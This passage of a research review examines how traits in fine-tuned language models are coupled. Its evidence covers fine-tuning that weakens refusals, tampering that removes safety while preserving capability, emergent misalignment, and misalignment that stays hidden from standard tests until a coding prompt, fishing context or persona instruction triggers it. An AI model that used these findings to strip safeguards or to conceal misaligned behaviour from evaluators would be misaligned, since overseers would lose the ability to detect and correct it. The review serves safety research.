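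The similarity of the two facts' gradients predicted the changes less well, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.69. This fits the formula above, where the side effect depends on the overlap between keys, though it is surprising if one thinks of editing as a training step.

General tests often miss such changes. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that MEMIT edits shifted GPT-2 XL's outputs but raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text only from 17.80 to 17.90. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss of general ability after editing a different type of model, but an average over unrelated tasks could hide local damage, as it did for the couches.

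The edit may also be shallower than it seems. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers edit a model to give English as an actress's native language, then ask it whether it is true or false that her native language is English. They conclude that editing forces in the new answer largely regardless of meaning.

### From facts to traits

Choosing a forget set is harder for a trait than for a fact. Flattering replies are often warm, so unlearning them could reduce warmth directly, just as deleting them from the training data could. Balancing warm and cool replies in the forget set, and keeping warm, frank ones in the retain set, would avoid much of this.

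Unlearning can cause damage beyond its target. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made models unlearn refusal on one subject, and the models also refused less on others. The drop tended to be larger on subjects the models represented more similarly to the first. But this result concerns one trait across several subjects, and it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the unlearning method.

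Wybitul's design could answer that question for two different traits. A developer could train several copies of a chatbot, varying how strictly each copy confines what it learns from flattering replies to a small group of weights. Every copy would then unlearn flattery by the same method and to the same extent. If warmth declined less in the copies with less overlap between the two traits, shared structure would be causing some of the damage. If it declined equally in all copies, the method or the choice of replies would be a more likely cause.

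Removing one trait without affecting another would be easier to interpret than collateral damage. If even one method eliminated flattery and left warmth intact, the two traits would be separable in that model, much as a single recombinant shows that two genes are separate. The developer would still have to check that the flattery was gone. The methods in Rinberg's study reduced performance on the original test questions much more than on new questions about the same topics, so a chatbot might stop flattering in the tested situations and continue elsewhere.

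## Do couplings survive further fine-tuning?

Most people who fine-tune a model want to add something, such as medical knowledge or a house style, but their training can also unintentionally change other traits. Researchers have studied this most closely for safety (here, refusing harmful requests) and its link to capability (scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning).

Training a model for a new capability might make it less safe, or making it less safe might reduce its capabilities. There is much more evidence for the first effect than for the second, so a model can lose many of its refusals and keep most of its usefulness.

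### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Other teams have since found the same in several families of open models, according to *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026). *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals weakened substantially after training on mathematics problems, though less than after training on harmful answers. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar effect after harmless training in step-by-step reasoning. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on a selected set of harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

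In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured safety and capability in the same models. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on a small set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then on a set 50 times as large. They used both full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small addition to them.

| Training | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: general knowledge | Qwen: harmful requests answered | Qwen: general knowledge |
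|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 69% | 7% | 74% |
| Small set, all weights | 75% | 55% | 64% | 70% |
| Large set, all weights | 71% | 28% | 58% | 51% |
| Small set, low-rank adaptation | 2% | 68% | 5% | 74% |
| Large set, low-rank adaptation | 45% | 65% | 9% | 72% |

The paper describes the loss of capability as mild, which is more accurate for Qwen than for Llama. The knowledge test offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The Llama model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing after training on the small set and nearly all of it after training on the large one. In the latter case, its answers to harmful requests may not have been very useful. Answering harmful requests is most clearly separated from losing capability in the low-rank adaptation run on the large set, where the Llama model answered 45% of harmful requests and scored only 3 points lower on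 knowledge.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss of safety as inevitable and analyses how it depends on factors such as the similarity between the safety data and the new data. "Inevitable" seems too strong. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that several medical models were less safe than the general models they came from, but one, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

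*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found only a modest loss of safety. Low-rank training on medical, legal or financial data raised the share of harmful requests that safety-trained models with 1 to 3 billion weights answered by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst case. One model's refusal rate at first seemed to collapse because the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe. The model wrote its refusals with a curly one, so the program counted them as harmful answers.

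### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a region of weight space specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. If safety had such a region, developers could protect it while training the rest of the model.

They took the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training. For each weight matrix, they split this difference into directions and ranked them by how much of the change each accounted for. The leading directions are the natural candidates for a safety subspace, and several proposed defences rely on them.

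They then fine-tuned the safe models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful answers. They split the resulting change in each weight matrix into a part inside the candidate subspace and a part outside it, so that they could add either part alone to the safe model. If the subspace were specific to safety, adding only the inside part should make the model more harmful but give it little of the improvement in mathematics. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen model after training on the mixture. A language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

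| Part of the change added to the safe model | Mathematics problems solved | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| The part along a random half of all directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| The part along the leading half | 55% | 1.80 |
| All of it | 60% | 2.16 |

The leading directions carried more of the harmfulness than random ones did, but also more of the mathematics. Leading and random subspaces of the same size captured about the same amount of the change, but a change of a given size had more effect in the leading ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to these directions, so safety training uses them for the same reason that any other training does.

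Discarding the inside part was no better as a defence. It reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as discarding random directions, but it reduced mathematical ability more.

A safety subspace might still lie outside the leading directions. The team therefore directly compared the changes from different kinds of training, using essentially the same overlap measure that Nadaf used for persona subspaces. Safety training and harmful training push refusal in opposite directions, so they should share a safety subspace if one exists. But the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training. Likewise, the activations from two collections of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts.

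The activation test compared the directions along which activations vary most, so it could have missed a direction that accounts for little of the variation but that the model uses to distinguish harmful prompts. Seth and colleagues cite work that found such a direction for refusal. They also say it is contested whether safety occupies a few directions in the weights.

Guo's team did find that safety is concentrated. They measured how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. The most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This concentration is compatible with overlap, because refusal can depend on a few directions that other behaviors also depend on.

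### Entangled but fragile

Training can easily damage safety even if safety shares its directions with everything else. Ordinary training can use those directions without maintaining safety, because its data give the model constant practice in answering and hardly any in refusing. The same change to the weights can also have very different effects on two behaviours.

Suppose a model chooses between two possible openings to a reply, and the preferred one leads by m logits. The model then picks the preferred opening with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If refusing a harmful request leads by 3, the model refuses 95% of the time. If the right answer to a factual question leads by 8, the model gives it 99.97% of the time. If fine-tuning then moves one shared direction and lowers both leads by 4, the model refuses only 27% of the time but still answers the factual question correctly 98% of the time.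 In this example, the shift lowers both leads equally, but only refusal becomes unreliable.

This also explains how a coupling can look one-way even though the inner product of two gradients is symmetric. Training on either behaviour can push the other equally hard, but the visible effects can differ.

Guo and colleagues found evidence that refusal fails in roughly this way. They translated the activations at each layer into the words those activations made most likely. After fine-tuning, the tendency to refuse still grew through the middle and late layers, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger.

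Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to 0% after training on the small set, and 50 did so after training on the large one. In a version with some extra safety training, making each reply begin with an apology cut the share from 86% to 35% without further training. The model probably still recognised harmful requests, since such small interventions would otherwise be unlikely to restore refusals.

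Another of their experiments gives little evidence about where in the network fine-tuning weakened refusal. They copied the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model at the start of its reply, which restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. But that activation determines the next word almost by itself, so copying it should restore the safe model's choice wherever the damage occurred.

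*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists three other explanations from earlier work for the fragility: safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, it relies on a small share of the weights, or the much larger body of pre-training data pulls the model back toward its old behaviour. The first explanation fits the effect of the apology particularly well.

Not every attempt at repair works. When Paramkusham mixed safety text into the fine-tuning data, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by 9.6 percentage points on average. That text consisted of preferred replies from a general dataset of human preferences, whereas Guo's safety examples were explicit refusals, which may explain why the results differed.

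### Does losing safety cost capability?

Harmless fine-tuning is a weak test of whether safety and capability are coupled, because it may lower both scores for separate reasons. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 open models to many kinds of tampering and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. All 21 became highly harmful within that limit, each with a worst result above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety was therefore not necessary for capability in any of them.

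The limit matters for interpreting such results. Without it, tampering cut one model's knowledge score from 59% to 18%. The model still counted as harmful because it complied with requests, although it could probably no longer give much practical help.

Making a model safer can lower its other scores a little or a lot. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples lowered the knowledge score of Guo's Llama model by 5.6 points and that of the Qwen model by 0.5. When Guo's team later repaired fine-tuned Llama models, knowledge scores rose slightly, but one version lost 10.6 points on a reading comprehension test.

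### Tying safety to capability on purpose

Capability doesn't normally depend on safety, so some researchers have tried to create that dependence. In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models, which would remain easy to fine-tune for legitimate purposes, but training them for harmful ones would fail.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed a method called SEAM that trains a model until the gradients of its loss on harmful answers and its loss on ordinary ones point in opposing directions. A training step that makes the model more harmful then also makes it worse at ordinary answers. A second part of the method makes harmful answers harder to learn, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model's ordinary performance. A third part keeps the model refusing harmful requests in the meantime.

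Before any attack, the protected Llama 2 model was nearly as capable as the original and learned four ordinary tasks about as well. The researchers then trained both models on categories of harmful material that SEAM had not covered. The table gives a classifier's harmfulness score and the average score on four general tests, both in per cent.

| Attack | Original: harmfulness | Original: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
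|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weak | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Moderate | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strong | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Under attack, the original model lost its safety but kept its capability, while the attack could not make the protected model harmful without ruining it. The opposing gradients seem to be responsible, because a version trained without them kept its capability under attack.

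The coupling did not take effect in every attack. When only 20% of the training data were harmful, the protected model's harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original. The protected model's capability hardly changed, so something other than self-destruction kept its harmfulness low.

Because the inner product is symmetric, ordinary training should also make harmful answers less likely in a SEAM model. Consistent with this, the SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts after fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless questions, compared with 90% for the original model. Other parts of the method could also explain the gap.

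Independent tests of similar defences have been discouraging. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, including one called SDD that is meant to degrade a model's answers if someone trains it to be harmful. For two of the three models they protected with SDD, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's. The 90% limit on capability applied here too, so SDD had failed to make the loss of safety bring a large loss of capability. Some other defences reduced capability before any tampering. A Llama model protected by one called TAR scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model.

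SEAM was not among the seven. Wang, Zhu and Wang tried several attacks designed to get around it, but they left open whether someone could pursue a particular harmful task while preserving the model's capability. They also could not test very large models. A more general reason for caution is that gradients change during training, so a coupling of this kind has to hold along every path that later training might take.

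### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment couples narrow bad training data to broad bad behaviour, but further training can quickly reverse the behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang's team started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it further on good data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. The team calls this emergent re-alignment. Zhang and colleagues mention two other studies that found quick ways to re-align such models.

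A shared persona feature would explain why a small amount of data was enough, since weakening one feature would weaken all the behaviours that depend on it. But the recovery was uneven. Every kind of misbehaviour declined on a wider set of tests, though some had not returned to the original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely than the one trained on secure code to keep writing insecure code. Health advice had apparently suppressed the broad misalignment while leaving more of this narrow habit in place, so fine-tuning can separate the two.

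Coupled traits can also emerge separately during fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

### An artefact of answer length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether re-alignment lasts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first phase made the model broadly misaligned, as expected. In the second, it became aligned again within 40 examples. In the third, it stayed aligned, as if the safe advice had made it resistant.

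The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They shortened the safe answers to match and repeated the experiment. The near-immediate recovery largely disappeared, and so did the immunity. The model now repeatedly became misaligned when trained on risky advice and recovered when trained on safe advice. Bad medical advice gave similar results.

Rao and colleagues did not establish why length had such an effect. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 safe examples may have trained the model more than 40 risky ones. The model might also have learned to associate long answers with caution. Either would make the content of the safe data look more influential than it was.

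This does not overturn OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data. But correct health advice differs from insecure code in many ways besides quality, and a comparison with answers matched for length would show how much of that recovery was due to the advice being good. Rao's evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one model and mainly one dataset.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of lasting change. Earlier work had reported that the direction of the trained weights turned suddenly when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn only once, in the first phase, and it did not coincide with the change in behaviour.

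Misalignment and refusal were also different traits in this model. Training on risky advice made it give misaligned answers to innocent questions, but did not strongly change its results on a standard test of harmful requests. A developer who checked only refusals after fine-tuning could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

A low misalignment rate at the end of training is not enough to show that a model has permanently recovered. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued with the method still in place. A stronger test would be to train the recovered model on bad data again, for longer than in the original experiment and with good and bad answers matched for length.

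By that test, neither the misaligned nor the re-aligned behaviour in Rao's model was permanent, but the coupling lasted. Each time the model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice again, its answers to unrelated questions got worse again. Re-alignment had lowered the misalignment rate without removing the coupling that let narrow data raise it.

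## Which kind of coupling is easier to break?

Re-alignment left the coupling in Rao's model intact. To break a coupling, a developer has to make one trait change without the other.

In genetics, recombination can separate two traits only if they depend on different genes. By analogy, developers should be able to separate traits that were merely bundled in a release by changing what goes into it, but traits that share a mechanism should stay together.

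The prediction about bundles mostly holds. The prediction about shared mechanisms is too pessimistic, because several interventions can separate traits that share a mechanism. Most of the effective interventions act before or during the training that would bring out the unwanted trait, and some only hide the trait.

### Leaving out or reweighting an ingredient

To separate correlated traits, a developer can return to the starting checkpoint and train again with less of one dataset, or none of it. Suppose the company in the hypothetical chatbot example halves the praise data and keeps all the comfort data. If each dataset drives its own trait, flattery falls from 40% to 25% and warmth stays at 60%. If both datasets strengthen the same feature, flattery falls only to 32.5%, and warmth also falls, to 52.5%.

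Retraining takes the most resources. For a release with six changes, leaving out one change at a time requires training seven versions, including the complete one, while a full factorial design requires 64.

The remedy also works only if the ingredient has not already contributed to a shared feature. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when an ingredient has. They fine-tuned two models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers in different proportions, then asked Betley's eight standard questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

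| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dilution almost eliminated misalignment on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, however, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% changed GPT-4o's misalignment rate by less than three percentage points. Some misalignment remained even when the share was 5%.

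A change of subject can have the same effect as a change of format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Reducing the share of harmful training data can therefore hide its effect instead of removing it. Leaving the data out completely is safer, but the developer needs a checkpoint from before the model trained on it.

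### Unlearning one side of a learned coupling

Leaving data out works against a learned coupling only if the developer does it before training the model on the documents that connect the two traits. Hahm and colleagues tested a remedy for a model already trained on such documents, which described Ducky as talking like a rubber duck and discouraging friendships. Before training the model to talk like the duck, they made it unlearn discouraging friendships, using 1,000 questions and answers that expressed that behaviour.

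Their method, negative preference optimisation, minimises the average of

L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the probability of an unwanted answer divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely. The loss's gradient shrinks as r approaches zero, whereas plain gradient ascent keeps lowering the answer's probability.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the first behaviour. It learned that behaviour as usual, but the second appeared in 0% of answers for all three invented characters. Without unlearning, the second behaviour had appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model.

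Unlearning the second behaviour works only if the developer already knows about the coupling. Before the final fine-tuning, that behaviour appeared in 0% of answers, so an ordinary test would have given the developer no reason to unlearn it. Prompts can help find couplings, because asking for the duck's voice also brought out the second behaviour. But the developer would still have to think of measuring attitudes to friendship after giving that prompt. With 100 traits there are 9,900 ordered pairs to check, counting each direction separately because some couplings seem to work in only one.

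The result also doesn't show that the link is gone, because unlearning may have suppressed the second behaviour without removing its connection to the first. Researchers could test this with the chain from the duck to whisky, since the documents connected the two only through discouraging friendships. If unlearning that middle behaviour also stopped the whisky recommendations, it would have broken the chain.

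The forum post *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms* proposes changing the link between traits more directly. The method freezes a small set of added weights that brings out a trait, then trains the base model underneath. The post reports that this can attach a love of owls to the misaligned persona, and can also weaken emergent misalignment, so that training on narrow harmful data has less effect on other subjects. This method also requires knowing which traits to separate.

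### Editing finished weights

Persona features are harder to remove once training is over. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tried three edits to finished weights, and none removed the misalignment:

- **Separating disposition from ability.** Nadaf tried to isolate the tendency to behave badly from the ability to portray a bad character, then remove only the tendency. The edit reduced the ability at least as much.
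- **Subtracting the persona's share of the weight change.** This share was only 0.3% of the total change from fine-tuning. Subtracting it did not reduce misalignment in any of three models.
- **Clearing the subspace from the weights that write to the activations.** Nadaf then added the persona direction to the edited model's activations in increasing amounts. Misaligned answers became more likely at the same dose as in the unedited model.

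After the last edit, Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again and found about 97% of it inside the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. A prompt like those used in inoculation, described below, made misaligned answers more likely again, although Nadaf tested this at only one dose. A developer who measured only the edited model's ordinary answers could have mistaken suppression for removal.

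These failures don't rule out editing. All three edits translated the persona subspace from activations into weights in the same simple way, and the resulting weight directions were barely related to misalignment. Fine-tuning concentrated its changes roughly a hundredfold in a different small set of directions, which Nadaf derived from the weight changes of the three misaligned models. Nadaf has not yet tried editing those directions in a finished model. The tests also measured the probabilities the model assigned to prewritten good and bad answers, not the answers it wrote itself.

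### Constraints during training

Interventions during training were more effective but had drawbacks. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations, this prevented misalignment but sacrificed performance on the narrow task. Removing the same subspace from the weight updates made almost no difference, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7%.

Nadaf also barred fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that the misaligned models share. This lowered the preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as barring random directions did. But the share of answers that a judge rated misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the statistical evidence for the effect was borderline. In exchange for this small reduction, the model lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request. Its score on a measure of this ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while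 the random constraint left it at 9.56.

Drake and Eberstadt had more success with Qwen2.5-32B. They removed a single persona direction while training the model to write insecure code, then restored the direction for testing. Among coherent answers in ordinary prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4%, so it could learn most of the narrow habit with less than half of the broad misalignment.

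Steering away from the persona during training instead increased the misalignment caused by bad medical advice, in both a smaller and a larger model. Steering away from random directions did not increase it at either size. Both results held across three training runs at each size, so the effect is specific to the persona direction.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the outcome depends on the data. In their account, the persona is a shortcut that the model can do without when learning to write insecure code. Bad medical advice is closer to the persona's own behaviour, so training counteracts the intervention by strengthening the persona further. But the two experiments used different interventions: one removed the direction, and the other subtracted a fixed amount of it. This difference may matter more than the data, since Nadaf's removal prevented misalignment even when the training data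 were openly bad advice.

The same reasoning suggests adding the persona instead. In what they call preventative steering, Runjin Chen's team added the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights needed to change less to produce it.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies this idea by changing the training prompts. The developer keeps the bad training examples but adds an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. An answer that follows an instruction is weaker evidence of the model's character than the same answer given unprompted, so training is less likely to change that character.

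In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested this on harmless traits that always occurred together. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. Choosing among the examples could not have separated these traits, because every example contained both.

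The team then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. These contained insecure code, cheating on tasks, and merely unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment for all three, but the models still learned the narrow habits. For insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

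Drake and Eberstadt measured how inoculation affects a model's activations. They presented the insecure code as a user-requested security exercise. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero, and fine-tuning barely moved the activations along the persona direction. But the share of insecure code also fell, from about 28% to 10%. Their instruction gave a reason for the flaws themselves, while Tan's gave a reason only for the malice, which may be why Tan's models kept writing insecure code.

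### Which traits inoculation can separate

A second paper of the same name, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), *Inoculation Prompting*, gives a simple formula for the effect on any trait:

change in the trait = k(t − e)

Here t is the trait's level in the training examples, and e is the level that the instruction produces before training. The factor k measures how much of the change carries over to conversations without the instruction. In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

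Suppose a chatbot scores 20 out of 100 for flattery and 30 for warmth, and its training replies score 80 and 70. The company wants only the warmth, so it adds an instruction to flatter. With k = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Trait | Score produced by the instruction before training | Gain from ordinary training | Gain from inoculated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 75 | 60 | 5 |
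| Warmth, if the instruction doesn't affect it | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Warmth, if the instruction also raises it | 65 | 40 | 5 |

Inoculation therefore blocks a wanted trait to the extent that asking for the unwanted trait brings out both. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, brief replies while asking for brevity, it learned almost all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When they trained it on empathetic, playful replies while asking for playfulness, it learned neither trait well. They suggest that playful replies tend to be empathetic too.

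Inoculation therefore works least well on traits that are already coupled. A company could easily check for such coupling before training by asking the original chatbot to flatter users and measuring how much warmer it becomes.

The method can reduce one trait without reducing another learned from the same data. In a maths experiment, users' solutions were always correct in the training data, and the replies said so and praised the users. The model then learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Most instructions that said the solution was correct, or told the model to act as if it were, reduced this false agreement. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement, which fits the evidence from Vennemeyer's team that the two are separate.

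The exact wording of the instruction also matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In four of five tests, instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions at all, so this way of choosing an instruction failed.

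The method has other weaknesses. Developers have to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and early experiments suggest that longer training may weaken the protection. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

### When the trait returns

Inoculated traits often come back when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used the prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant" and got misaligned answers from similar models, but it did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

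Their most extreme case used a small dataset of answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked in that format. The researchers inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and in seven the rate fell to 1% or less. Restoring the instruction raised the rate in the successfully inoculated models to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also made them answer as Hitler a substantial share of the time.

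These results complicate the interpretation of Betley's educational control, which works much like inoculation because the user asks for the flawed code. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the questions as preparation for a class. In GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. Stating a good purpose can therefore keep the misalignment out of ordinary conversations without preventing it entirely.

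Training a model on answers it wrote itself under the instruction sometimes seems to help. After training on deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers with the instruction restored if it had written the training data itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

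This dependence on context also makes inoculation experiments harder to interpret. A trait might weaken simply because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a critique by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who argue that this effect confounds the published results. The difference in prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers's team found that unrelated instructions, which also change the prompt, worked much less well.

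### Does the genetic prediction hold?

| Type of coupling | Intervention | Timing | Effect on the unwanted trait | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release bundle | Leave out one ingredient | Before retraining | Should disappear if its cause is separate | One new version per ingredient |
| Bundle within each example | Inoculation (Tan and colleagues) | During training | Model learns capitals without Spanish | GPT-4.1 learned capitals less well |
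| Learned coupling | Unlearn the second behaviour (Hahm and colleagues) | Before fine-tuning on the first | From 23–93% to 0% | Developer must know the coupling |
| Persona feature | Dilute the bad data (Dubiński and colleagues) | During training | Below 0.4% in GPT-4o, but 22–25% with a coding prompt | Hides the problem from standard tests |
| Persona feature | Remove the subspace (Nadaf) | During training | From 27.7% to 0% | Model doesn't learn the narrow task |
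| Persona feature | Remove one direction (Drake and Eberstadt) | During training | 2.0%, against 5.1% with a random direction | Small loss of the narrow habit |
| Persona feature | Steer away (Drake and Eberstadt) | During training | Rises from 24% to 50%, or from 19% to 28% | Makes the problem worse |
| Persona feature | Inoculation (Drake and Eberstadt) | During training | From 4.75% to 0% | Can return with certain prompts |
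| Persona feature | Edit the weights (Nadaf) | After training | No reliable reduction | Persona subspace remains |

The prediction holds for release bundles, but almost by definition, since a bundle is a set of traits with separate causes. The prediction also understates what developers can do. Genes that always occur together can't separate until recombination produces a new combination, but Tan's model learned to write in capital letters and not in Spanish, even though every training example used both.

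The prediction for shared mechanisms is wrong if it means that the traits can't be separated. Drake and Eberstadt's models kept much of the narrow habit while losing most of the broad misalignment. Conner's radish results are a better guide than the simple rule, because deliberate selection could still change one floral trait relative to the other. Developers can likewise choose an intervention that acts on the difference between two traits.

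Timing often matters more than the type of coupling. In the cleanest comparison, Nadaf removed the same subspace from the activations at two times. Removing it throughout fine-tuning eliminated the misalignment, while removing it afterwards, as the model wrote its answers, eliminated only 36% of it. Most other comparisons between early and late interventions also involve different methods, so they are weaker evidence.

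Acting early isn't always better, however. Steering away from the persona during training made misalignment worse. Repairing a model late can also work better than mixing in good data from the start. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. When they mixed the two kinds of data instead, the rate was 22.3%, even with four helpful answers for every insecure program. Rao's results suggest, though, that new bad data could bring the hidden misalignment back after a late repair.
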